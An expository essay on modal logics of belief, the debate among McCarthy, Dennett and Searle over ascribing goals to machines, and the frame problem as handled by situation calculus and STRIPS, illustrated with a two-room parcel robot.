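# Formal logics of belief and desire for ascribing goals to artificial agents, and the frame problem

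## What it means to ascribe a belief or a goal to a machine

Logics of belief and desire are formal languages for stating what an agent takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about. Philosophers developed the first ones to study how people reason about knowledge and belief. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted them, both to write programs that reason about other agents and to describe programs from the outside. Describing a system as having a belief, goal or intention is called ascription, and it does not require that anyone programmed it into the system.

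Describing a machine in terms of beliefs and goals requires a theory of action. "The robot went next door because it wants the parcel there" explains the robot's behaviour only if one can work out what going next door changes and what it leaves unchanged. The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without an endless list. Most formal work on belief and desire, and on the frame problem, assumes that a designer writes down the agent's beliefs, goals and actions, but nobody writes these down for a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training.

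Suppose someone watches a machine at work and says, "This machine wants the parcel in room B." Before formalizing that statement in a logic, we need to ask the simpler question of what would make it true or, if truth is too strict a standard, what would make it useful.

### A robot, a parcel and two rooms

Suppose the machine is a robot that works in two rooms, A and B, joined by a door. The rooms contain one parcel. The robot has three actions. It can go to the other room if the door is open. It can pick up the parcel if they are in the same room and the gripper is empty. It can put the parcel down if it is holding it.

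A fluent is a fact that can change over time. Here there are four: whether the robot is in A, whether the parcel is in A, whether the robot is holding the parcel, and whether the door is open. A state settles all of them at once. Four yes-or-no fluents give sixteen combinations, but a robot that holds the parcel must be in the same room as the parcel, which rules out four and leaves twelve states. An action takes the world from one state to another. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. If the robot can see only the room it is in, its policy might be this:

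- holding the parcel in A: go;
- holding the parcel in B: put it down;
- empty-handed in A, parcel in view: pick it up;
- empty-handed in B, parcel in view: do nothing;
- empty-handed, no parcel in view: go.

If the robot starts in B with the parcel in A and the door open, it goes to A, picks up the parcel, returns to B, puts the parcel down and stops. Most people watching would say that it wants the parcel in B. But the program's five lines have no entry for a want or for a belief about where the parcel is, so anyone who says this has to defend it by some means other than finding the goal in the program.

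### Belief as truth in every accessible world

The standard formal account of belief goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. A belief rules out some of the ways things might be and leaves others open. Call one complete way things might be a possible world. The accessibility relation, R, picks out for an agent in a given world the worlds compatible with its beliefs there. The modal operator BEL turns a statement p into the statement that the agent believes p, and its meaning is:

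BEL p is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world w′ such that w R w′.

The robot is standing empty-handed in A, with the parcel in view and a camera too poor to show whether the door is open. Two worlds are compatible with its beliefs. The door is open in w₁ and shut in w₂, but the parcel is in A in both, so the robot believes that the parcel is in A. It believes neither that the door is open nor that it is shut, since each holds in only one of the worlds. It does believe that the door is either open or shut, since that holds in both. In this model, lacking a belief is therefore different from believing the opposite.

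The actual world need not be among the accessible ones. Suppose someone has moved the parcel to B and left an identical box in A. The parcel is now in B in the actual world, w₀, but the robot's accessible worlds are still w₁ and w₂, so it falsely believes that the parcel is in A. Logicians who want an operator for knowledge rule this out by making every world accessible from itself, so that whatever the agent knows is true.

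### What the axioms demand

Logics of belief usually adopt four axioms, which go by traditional labels, and one rule of inference.

- K: BEL(p → q) → (BEL p → BEL q). An agent that believes that p implies q, and believes p, also believes q.
- D: BEL p → ¬BEL ¬p. An agent does not believe both a statement and its negation.
- 4: BEL p → BEL BEL p. An agent that believes something believes that it believes it.
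- 5: ¬BEL p → BEL ¬BEL p. An agent that lacks a belief believes that it lacks it.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is BEL p.

K holds for any accessibility relation, because if "p implies q" and p are both true at every accessible world, q is true there too. The other axioms constrain the relation. D requires that every world have at least one world accessible from it. If a world had none, BEL p would be true there for every p, even a contradiction, because there would be no accessible world where p was false. Axiom 4 requires that any world accessible from an accessible world be accessible itself. Axiom 5 requires that any two worlds accessible from the same world be accessible from each other.

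The robot meets all these conditions if the worlds accessible from each of w₀, w₁ and w₂ are exactly w₁ and w₂. "The robot believes the parcel is in A" is then true at w₁ and w₂, so at w₀ the robot believes that it believes this. It also believes that it does not believe the door is open.

K and necessitation together imply that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so necessitation gives BEL(p → q), and K turns this into BEL p → BEL q. Necessitation alone implies that the agent believes every logical truth, however long. This problem is called logical omniscience. It does little harm for a robot with one parcel, but an agent that believed the axioms of arithmetic would also believe every theorem that follows from them, including the ones nobody has proved. Giving up D, 4 or 5 does not help, because the problem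 comes from the definition of BEL. If q is true in every world where p is true, and p is true in all the agent's accessible worlds, then q is true in all of them too.

In another respect, the definition matches ordinary talk about belief well. Outside such talk, replacing one description of a thing with another does not change whether a sentence is true. If the parcel is the heaviest object in the building, then "the parcel is in A" and "the heaviest object in the building is in A" are true or false together. Yet the robot can believe the first and not the second, because BEL depends on its accessible worlds rather than the actual one, and in one of those worlds the heaviest object may be a filing cabinet in B. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) treats this failure of substitution as one of two working marks of mental vocabulary in general, the other being a failure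 of ordinary quantifiers.

Possible-worlds semantics cannot distinguish between two descriptions that are true in exactly the same worlds. If a parcel must be in either room A or room B, "the parcel is in B" and "the parcel is not in A" are such descriptions, so an agent in this semantics cannot believe one without believing the other. Later logics that added operators for goals and intentions have the same limitation, so an agent in them cannot want one without wanting the other.

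Possible-worlds semantics takes the accessibility relation as given. For a real machine, somebody has to decide which worlds are compatible with its beliefs, and the semantics includes no method for doing this.

### McCarthy's criteria and the thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, set two standards for ascribing a belief or a want to a machine. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair it. He thought such ascription was perhaps never logically required, even for people.

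McCarthy gave several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a machine even when someone with the full program listing could simulate it instead. The listing does not show what state the program is in at a given moment, and the simulation may run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations establishes a general statement about how the program behaves. Programmers also often find a fault by asking which false belief the program has, and then read only enough of the code to see how the belief got there. These reasons all concern the limits of an observer's knowledge, which is why McCarthy held that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

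McCarthy then asked how to tell a good ascription from a bad one. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when in internal state s. The observer chooses the language of p, and the machine need not store any sentences. Many such predicates are possible for one machine, so McCarthy introduced a second predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. B is good if the beliefs it ascribes are those we would expect the machine to have, even if they are false. He called this a second-order definition because it sets conditions on a whole scheme of ascription rather than on individual beliefs.

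McCarthy's conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine are deliberately loose. The set of beliefs should contain the more obvious consequences of some of its members, change in reasonable ways through inference, observation or messages from outside, and be as consistent as possible. If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. When two schemes explain the same behaviour and the same internal changes, the one with fewer beliefs is preferred, so a stone has none. These conditions are much weaker than the axioms, because K and necessitation require the machine to believe every consequence of its beliefs, and D requires complete consistency.

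McCarthy's test case was a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs about the room's temperature (too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or the belief that it believes the room is too hot.

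That last point conflicts with axiom 4. Axiom 5 and necessitation also fail, because the thermostat has no beliefs about the beliefs it lacks or about logical truths. One could still describe the thermostat with the full set of axioms, but only by adding an unlimited number of beliefs that explain none of its behavior, and McCarthy's preference for economy counts against that.

McCarthy admitted that the benefit in this case is modest. He found a better example in his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water but could not, because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in mental terms let him separate false beliefs from failed attempts, and so identify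 which part to inspect for each possible fault.

McCarthy argued that statements about a machine's beliefs or attempts can be true even if nothing in its hardware is labelled "belief" or "attempt", because some concepts have a definite meaning only inside an approximate theory, one that tracks certain features of the world and ignores the rest. He illustrated this with a theory in which a quantity u depends on three others, u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If all three are now 1, then within the theory u is 3 and would be 5 if x were 2, because "if x were 2" means changing x while holding y and z fixed. Outside the theory, changing x might also change y, and then there is no single answer to what u would be. McCarthy argued that two ski instructors can settle whether a pupil would have stayed upright with bent knees because they share a theory of skiing in which the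 knees are a separate variable.

Intention works the same way on this account. An output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying this test requires a theory in which intention can be varied on its own. For the parcel robot, the theory might have two components, where the robot takes the parcel to be and where it wants it. In this theory, a robot that wanted the parcel in A would have left it there. No single item in the five-line policy corresponds to the second component. To change the goal, one would have to rewrite several lines together, and more than one rewrite might qualify. The claim about the goal is therefore exact within the theory but may have no definite counterpart in the code. McCarthy accepted this, and warned that a useful concept may seem to vanish if one examines it too closely.

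### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett reached a similar position by considering prediction. His 1971 paper starts with someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could take what Dennett called the physical stance and predict the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The player could also take the design stance and predict it from the program, assuming that everything works as designed. But the best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for their own designers to predict that way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player ascribes certain information and goals to the machine, assumes that it is rational, and works out its best move. Dennett declined at that point to argue over whether the computer "really" has beliefs, since the player would work out the move the same way whatever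 the information and goals were called.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) argued more boldly in *True Believers* that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. An observer who takes this stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The observer can choose whether to take the stance, but whether the predictions come true is an objective matter. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they did not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares.

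The parcel robot passes a small test of this kind. If someone carries the parcel back to A, an observer who has never seen the policy can predict from the supposed goal that the robot will fetch it again.

Dennett also gave a reason for assuming something close to logical omniscience. He argued in the 1971 paper that ascribing beliefs to a creature yields no predictions unless one supposes that it also believes what follows from them, because otherwise nothing rules out its doing something stupid in the face of everything it believes. In *True Believers*, the observer starts by assuming that people believe all the implications of their beliefs and no contradictory pairs, then weakens this assumption as circumstances require. K, necessitation and D are thus an idealisation to start from. Dennett set aside the problem of how to revise it for an agent with limited powers of inference, which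 he considered knotty, and the axioms do not solve it either.

Dennett held that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, but McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities singly. In notes on Dennett's work, McCarthy (1979) doubted that a belief always needs an accompanying goal. He compared insisting on the full set of mental qualities to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense.

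McCarthy and Dennett agreed that rival ascriptions would seldom be a problem in practice. McCarthy compared the task to breaking a cipher, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. Dennett allowed that two schemes might do about equally well for one person, but thought the possibility negligible in practice. The parcel robot, however, does so little that its behaviour is like a very short message. "It wants the parcel in B" and "it wants the parcel out of A" fit everything it does equally well, and could be told apart only if there were a third room. Later work has studied mathematically whether a trained agent's behaviour is extensive enough to settle such ties.

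### Does this make belief too cheap?

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's thermostat example showed that the whole approach was absurd. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) introduced the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states, and did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

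Searle wrote that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, that the study of the mind starts from facts like this, and that a theory that denies it is false. Real beliefs, he argued, can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and a piece of metal on the wall cannot have beliefs of any of these kinds. A theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats also could not explain what distinguishes minds from other things, because it implies that "the mind is everywhere." He thought people ascribe beliefs to tools metaphorically, extending their own intentionality (the property of being about something) to them because tools serve human purposes.

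Giving the computer a camera and motors would not answer Searle's objection, because the man in the Chinese room could handle symbols that came from a camera and went to motors and still not know what they meant. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to ascribe mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he said we would withdraw the ascription on learning that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. By that standard, we would stop ascribing a want to the parcel robot once we had read its five-line program.

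In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misread him and denied that all machinery has beliefs. He argued that ascribing belief to a system is useful only when somebody's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, which is sometimes true of a thermostat. A child who hears that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot learns something true about the device through concepts the child already has. The theory also includes the simple case for the sake of harder ones, just as the number system includes 0 and 1 although nobody needs arithmetic to count a single object. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero.

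Dennett began his defence of the intentional stance with an apparent counterexample. One can describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which always correctly predicts that it will stay put. But everyone already knew the lectern would not move, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. Requiring added predictive power excludes lecterns but does not clearly exclude thermostats, which engineers can also predict without the stance.

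He argued that thermostats differ in degree from systems that clearly have beliefs. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other devices, so its internal state is hardly about temperature. The thermostat could also be given an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer cold from "Winnipeg in December", and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the device would still work, until practically one interpretation of its state is left. On this view there is "no magic moment" at which representation begins. The parcel robot is near the bottom of the scale, since its five rules could as easily move a file between two folders on a disk.

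Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dennett, proposed a stricter test, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under this condition, we are justified in explaining an animal's behaviour by its desire for food when it seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single mechanical explanation covers just that range of behaviour. A plain thermostat seems to fail this test, because one temperature-sensitive switch accounts for everything it does. The test improves on Searle's withdrawal rule by letting someone who knows the mechanism continue to ascribe goals.

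The dispute over thermostats rests on a disagreement about human mental states. Searle held that these have an intentionality of their own, while artefacts get theirs from their makers and users. Dennett has written that he never believed in underived intentionality, in people or anything else, and McCarthy (1986), in a letter to Dennett, sided with him against Searle. If Dennett is right, a machine's goals are not specially defective for depending on an interpretation.

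Searle, by his own account, asserted his point about thermostats without arguing for it, and it does not undermine McCarthy's case that such ascriptions are useful, since it was still worth describing the stuck valve as a failed attempt. It is harder to show that the ascriptions are legitimate. McCarthy's own standard was that an ascription should express the same information about a machine as about a person, and "she thinks the room is too hot" normally implies that she knows what a room is and might be persuaded otherwise. Neither is true of a thermostat or the parcel robot. "This machine wants the parcel in room B" is therefore much easier to defend as a summary that supports predictions than as the same kind of statement one makes about a colleague.

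## The frame problem and the STRIPS answer, 1969 to 1986

To predict from the goal "parcel in B" that the parcel robot will fetch the parcel, an observer has to work out the result of each action. The robot can pick up the parcel in room A only if the parcel is still there when it arrives, and it can return only if the door is still open. People take both conditions for granted, but a program that reasons in logic has to derive them. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) found that the obvious axioms are not enough to derive them.

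### The situation calculus

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that some course of action will achieve its goal. Their language for such proofs, the situation calculus, is predicate logic that can also refer to situations. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write one down in full, so the program has only some facts about it. Each fluent takes a situation as an argument, so RobotIn(A, s) means the robot is in room A in situation s. The term result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when the agent performs action a in s.

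Later authors usually define a situation as a history of actions. In Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2003), picking up two objects in a different order leads to a different situation, even if the resulting states look identical. The formulas below work under either definition.

An effect axiom describes what an action changes. For the robot going from room x to room y, it is:

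∀x ∀y ∀s [RobotIn(x, s) ∧ DoorOpen(s) → RobotIn(y, result(go(x, y), s))]

Let S₀ be the starting situation, with the robot in B, the parcel in A, the gripper empty and the door open. Let S₁ be result(go(B, A), S₀). The axiom correctly entails RobotIn(A, S₁), but it does not entail DoorOpen(S₁). A conclusion follows from an axiom only if it is true in every world where the axiom is true, and the axiom is true in a world where a spring shuts the door behind the robot. The axiom also does not entail that the parcel is in A in S₁, since the axiom is true in a world where the parcel vanishes as the robot sets off.

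The missing premises are frame axioms, which state that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged:

∀x ∀y ∀s [DoorOpen(s) → DoorOpen(result(go(x, y), s))]

∀x ∀y ∀z ∀s [ParcelIn(z, s) ∧ ¬Holding(s) → ParcelIn(z, result(go(x, y), s))]

The axiom for the parcel includes the condition ¬Holding(s) because a parcel in the gripper travels with the robot.

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem in an example where one person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it. They wrote seven premises, including that the caller has a telephone, that the other person is at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. They could not prove that the conversation would take place, because the premises did not rule out the caller's telephone disappearing, or the other person leaving home, while the caller looked up the number. They rewrote the premise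 about looking up numbers to rule out both, and called the additions "quite ad hoc".

The repaired premise is also doubtful for real telephone calls. Schubert (1990) pointed out in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that nothing guarantees the other person will stay put while the caller consults the phone book. The robot's frame axiom for the door has the same weakness, because it is false if somebody else can shut the door while the robot is walking.

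### How many frame axioms?

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at about 2 × actions × fluents, because each pair needs one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false. With 100 actions and 100 fluents, that is up to 20,000 axioms. Most would be facts that nobody would think to write down. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object's colour does not change when someone uses the phone or when Canada elects a new prime minister.

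The parcel robot's world has one parcel, three actions and four fluents, so it needs at most 24 frame axioms, two for each pair of action and fluent. Picking up and putting down each leave three fluents unchanged. Going leaves two unchanged, and also leaves the parcel's location unchanged if the gripper is empty. That makes nine cases in which a fluent stays the same, each needing up to two axioms.

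McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem and suggested some possible solutions. One was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged." They took the idea from programming, where an assignment such as location(p) := y changes one variable and leaves the others as they were. Another was to add operators such as "normally" and "consistent" to the logic, an early form of the default reasoning that other researchers developed from 1980. They warned that these operators might prove useless. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, described the approaches researchers were pursuing, said he was not prepared to present a solution, and invited readers to suggest improvements.

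### Green's planner

The frame problem was already a practical obstacle by then, because Cordell Green had built a planner that worked by proving theorems in a logic of this kind. Green stated each task as a claim that a suitable situation exists. For the parcel robot, the claim would be:

∃s [ParcelIn(B, s) ∧ ¬Holding(s)]

If the proof is constructive, it yields a particular s as well as showing that there is one, and that s contains the plan:

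s = result(putdown, result(go(A, B), result(pickup, result(go(B, A), S₀))))

Read from the inside out, the term is a list of instructions: go to A, pick up the parcel, go to B, put it down.

In *Planning*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) show how a theorem prover builds such a term, using the example of moving an object from a table to the floor. The prover assumes that the object is not on the floor in any situation the agent can reach, and tries to derive a contradiction. The effect axiom for dropping contradicts this assumption if the situation s results from dropping the object. The agent must be holding the object to drop it, and by the effect axiom for picking up, the agent holds the object after picking it up. An extra "answer" term records each choice, and by the end of the proof this term contains the plan to pick up the object and then drop it.

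Brachman and Levesque left frame axioms out of this example to keep it short, but the parcel plan needs them. A proof that the plan's four actions work has four steps about what the actions change: the robot gets to A, the gripper closes on the parcel, the parcel gets to B, and the gripper lets go. Seven more steps are about what the actions don't change. For instance, the door must still be open after the robot reaches A and after it picks up the parcel, and the robot must not lose the parcel on the way back.

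In *STRIPS*, a report of October 1970, Nils Nilsson and Richard Fikes, who were working on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described two faults in Green's planner (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970). The first was that it combined the search for a sequence of actions with the search for proofs that a given action was possible or that the goal was true at a given point. A general theorem prover cannot treat these searches differently, and they called the result "gross inefficiency". They considered the need for frame axioms an even more serious fault. After every move the planner tried, it might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been.

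Fikes and Nilsson (1971) reported in *STRIPS* that Green's program had failed on a task in which a robot gathers three boxes in one place. The task takes four actions: going to a box, pushing it, going to another box and pushing that one. Green's program had solved only a simpler version that needed two actions.

These failures do not prove that planning in the situation calculus has to be slow. *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* (2023) calls the view that such planning cannot be efficient a "common incorrect belief", and presents the design of a new planner that works by proving theorems in the situation calculus. Green's difficulties may therefore have come more from the theorem provers of his time than from the calculus.

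### How STRIPS works

Nilsson and Fikes's program, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), uses a theorem prover only to answer questions about one state of the world at a time. A separate procedure moves from one state to the next. The designer supplies an initial world model, a set of operators and a goal.

A world model is a set of formulas with no situation argument. At the start of the parcel task it is:

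M₀ = {RobotIn(B), ParcelIn(A), HandEmpty, DoorOpen}

These formulas are all atoms, meaning single statements with no "not", "and" or "or". The original STRIPS also allowed more complex formulas, such as the general rule that an object in one place is not in another.

A STRIPS operator describes an action by a precondition P, a delete list D and an add list A. If P follows from the current model M, the operator is applicable, and the new model is:

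M′ = (M − D) ∪ A

The procedure removes the facts in D and then adds the facts in A, so a fact on both lists ends up in the model. It leaves all other facts unchanged, on the frame assumption that an action changes only the facts listed among its effects. Nilsson and Fikes wrote that "the unnamed relations remain valid". They justified the assumption by noting that most facts in a typical world model do not change when a robot acts. Many of these facts describe rooms, walls and doors. The assumption also saved memory, since STRIPS could store the initial model once and record each later one as a short list of additions and deletions.

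The parcel robot needs four operators, in which x and y stand for different rooms.

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| go(x, y) | RobotIn(x), HandEmpty, DoorOpen | RobotIn(x) | RobotIn(y) |
| carry(x, y) | RobotIn(x), ParcelIn(x), Holding, DoorOpen | RobotIn(x), ParcelIn(x) | RobotIn(y), ParcelIn(y) |
| pickup(x) | RobotIn(x), ParcelIn(x), HandEmpty | HandEmpty | Holding |
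| putdown | Holding | Holding | HandEmpty |

No operator needs to specify that the door stays open, because DoorOpen remains in the model unless an operator deletes it, and none does. But the table needs two operators for what was one action, going to the other room, because an operator's lists are the same whatever else is true, and the parcel moves only if the robot is holding it. If the designer wrote only one operator and forgot the parcel, the robot could carry the parcel to B while ParcelIn(A) stayed in the model.

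HandEmpty is included because lists of atoms cannot express "not holding". Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, describe the same device in the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a robot stacks blocks. There the atom clear(a) replaces a set of negative facts, such as that b is not on a and c is not on a. They also show that if an operator adds facts without deleting the ones they replace, a block that the robot has just unstacked is listed as both on the table and on another block.

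### The parcel task, step by step

The goal is also a formula, and STRIPS has solved the problem once it can prove that formula from the current model. The goal for this task is ParcelIn(B) ∧ HandEmpty. ParcelIn(B) alone would be a poor choice, since it is already true when the robot arrives in B with the parcel in its gripper, and STRIPS would stop there.

STRIPS could have tried every applicable operator, then every operator applicable after that, and so on. Fikes and Nilsson expected this to produce far too many models, so they borrowed a strategy from the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The strategy is to find a difference between the present state and the goal, then look for an operator that would reduce it.

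1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from M₀. It can prove HandEmpty but not ParcelIn(B), and it keeps the unfinished proof as the difference.
2. It searches the add lists for something that would let the proof continue. Only carry adds a fact about where the parcel is, so STRIPS selects carry(A, B) and makes its precondition a subgoal.
3. In M₀, this subgoal lacks RobotIn(A) and Holding. Suppose STRIPS works on Holding. The relevant operator is pickup(A), whose precondition becomes another subgoal.
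4. That subgoal lacks only RobotIn(A). The operator go(B, A) would add it, and the precondition of go(B, A) is true in M₀.

STRIPS can now apply go(B, A), then pickup(A), then carry(A, B), because each makes the next one applicable. It then returns to the main goal and finds a new difference. ParcelIn(B) is now true, but HandEmpty, which was true at the start, no longer is. STRIPS finds that putdown adds HandEmpty, applies it, and proves the goal.

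| Operator applied | Deleted | Added | World model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | RobotIn(B), ParcelIn(A), HandEmpty, DoorOpen |
| go(B, A) | RobotIn(B) | RobotIn(A) | RobotIn(A), ParcelIn(A), HandEmpty, DoorOpen |
| pickup(A) | HandEmpty | Holding | RobotIn(A), ParcelIn(A), Holding, DoorOpen |
| carry(A, B) | RobotIn(A), ParcelIn(A) | RobotIn(B), ParcelIn(B) | RobotIn(B), ParcelIn(B), Holding, DoorOpen |
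| putdown | Holding | HandEmpty | RobotIn(B), ParcelIn(B), HandEmpty, DoorOpen |

DoorOpen is in every row, and STRIPS never had to prove that it should be.

Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on a floor plan of four rooms off a corridor, with three boxes and a light switch too high for the robot to reach. The program took 66 seconds to work out how to push the boxes together, 113 seconds to work out how to turn on the light, and 123 seconds to find a route to a place in another room. For each task, it applied no operators beyond those in the finished plan. Although STRIPS had no frame axioms to deal with, it still spent between 73 and 85 per cent of the time proving theorems.

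The plan for the light switch had a pointless detour. The robot was to climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. Fikes and Nilsson put this down to the search, which tended to follow one line of attack as far as it would go. It is a warning to anyone who tries to work out a planner's goal by watching what it does, as later researchers did with STRIPS models, because the first climb served no purpose at all. (The real robot could neither climb boxes nor work light switches, so this plan remained on paper.)

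### Where the goal and the frame assumption come from

The goal in a STRIPS planner is a single formula, whereas changing the goal of the parcel robot's five-line policy meant rewriting several lines together. If ParcelIn(A) replaces ParcelIn(B), the same operators yield plans for bringing the parcel to A. McCarthy's test for deliberate action depends on what the machine would have done if its intentions had been different, and for a STRIPS planner that question therefore has a definite answer.

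But STRIPS has a goal only because the designer gave it one. It generates subgoals from the preconditions of its operators and discards them after using them. It cannot choose between goals or give one up as not worth pursuing. McCarthy and Hayes likewise assumed that their reasoning program's goals would be "as given by the experimenter". They mentioned simulating natural selection among computer programs as another possible way to produce intelligence, but thought it dangerous because the designer might not understand how the resulting program worked and could lose control of it.

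The world model comes closer to a set of beliefs. One can treat every possible world in which the model's formulas are true as accessible. If the original STRIPS had neither DoorOpen nor its negation in the model, worlds with an open door and worlds with a shut one would both be accessible, so the robot would have no belief about whether the door was open. Deletion fits this picture because Nilsson and Fikes deleted facts that had become uncertain as well as facts that had become false. Later versions usually add the closed-world assumption, under which any atom missing from the model is false. This leaves only one accessible world, so the robot believes each atom to be either true or false.

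STRIPS is not logically omniscient in practice. Its theorem prover stops trying to prove a formula after a set amount of effort, and STRIPS then treats the formula as unproved, even if it follows from the model.

These beliefs leave out an assumption that the robot's plan depends on. No formula in the model states that going through a door leaves it open. Nilsson and Fikes deliberately moved the updating of models out of the logic and into what they called a "special extra-logical mechanism". The theorem prover can establish that the door is open in a given model, but it cannot be used to explain why the door is still open in the next one. An observer may well ascribe to the robot the belief that doors stay open, but this would describe how the update procedure works.

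McCarthy later showed that one can write the procedure as an axiom. His note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) treats propositions as objects and uses db(p, s) to mean that proposition p is in the database belonging to situation s. When the precondition of action a is true in s, the axiom amounts to this:

db(p, result(a, s)) ≡ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s)) ∨ add(p, a, s)

So p is in the new database if the action adds it, or if p was in the old database and the action does not delete it. If the precondition is false, the database stays as it was. This brings the frame assumption back into the logic, but as a statement about the contents of a database. Those contents may not be true of the rooms and the parcel.

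### When the update can be trusted

Suppose the robot is in A with the parcel, empty-handed, and someone adds the atom Together to the model, meaning that the robot and the parcel are in the same room. This is true. The robot then goes to B. The operator go(A, B) deletes RobotIn(A) and adds RobotIn(B), and the model becomes:

{RobotIn(B), ParcelIn(A), HandEmpty, DoorOpen, Together}

Together is now false, but the operator does not list it, so STRIPS keeps it in the model. If the designer had used Together as a precondition for picking up the parcel, STRIPS would plan to pick up in B a parcel that is still in A. Every other fact in the model is correct. The error comes from adding a fact that was true when it was added. In his note, McCarthy credits Vladimir Lifschitz with pointing out that a working STRIPS system can be "unstable" in this way.

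Nilsson and Fikes had seen that derived facts can go out of date. Their example was NEXTTO(B1, B2), which follows from the positions of two boxes and may become false when one moves. They divided predicates into primitive ones, such as those for position, and the rest. Operators had to list only their effects on primitive facts. Each derived fact carried a record of the primitive facts behind it, and STRIPS would check that these were still in the model before using the derived fact. Under this scheme, Together would depend on RobotIn(A) and ParcelIn(A), and would lapse when the robot left A.

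Lifschitz worked out a general condition in *On the Semantics of STRIPS*, a paper for a 1986 workshop. One might start by requiring that any sentence true before an action, and not on its delete list, is true afterwards. Almost no operator could meet this requirement. Take the sentence "the robot or the parcel is in B", which is true at the start of the parcel task because the robot is in B. After go(B, A), both are in A and the sentence is false. If it stayed in the model, then, since the robot is not in B, the theorem prover could conclude that the parcel must be. STRIPS would declare the task complete after one step. (The 1970 version escapes this particular trap, because it deletes every clause that contains a deleted atom.)

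The way out is to require persistence only of atoms. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a restatement of Lifschitz's definition and theorem for the proof checker Isabelle, allows only atoms in the initial model and on the add lists. An operator is then sound for a real action if the following are true in every state that satisfies its precondition:

- the agent can perform the action;
- every atom that was true and is not on the delete list is still true afterwards;
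- every atom on the add list is true afterwards.

Because this version uses the closed-world assumption, it also requires that false atoms stay false unless the operator adds them, and that deleted atoms become false unless it adds them back. The theorem is that if the initial model is true of the starting state and every operator is sound, then the agent can carry out any plan STRIPS accepts, and the final model will be true of the resulting state. The proof goes one action at a time. If the model is true before an action, then so is the precondition STRIPS derived from it. The agent can therefore perform the action, and the conditions on the lists make the new model true too.

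In the example above, go(A, B) is unsound because Together was true and becomes false, but is not on the delete list. A spring on the door would make the same operator unsound for a different reason, and the designer would have to add DoorOpen to its delete list. In both cases, the designer has to notice the problem. The frame assumption spares the designer from listing what an action leaves unchanged, but only if the list of what it changes is complete. Schubert later argued that ordinary deduction can justify the STRIPS shortcut, given axioms that list every action that can produce a given change. This is close to the idea behind successor state axioms, and it still requires someone to supply the lists.

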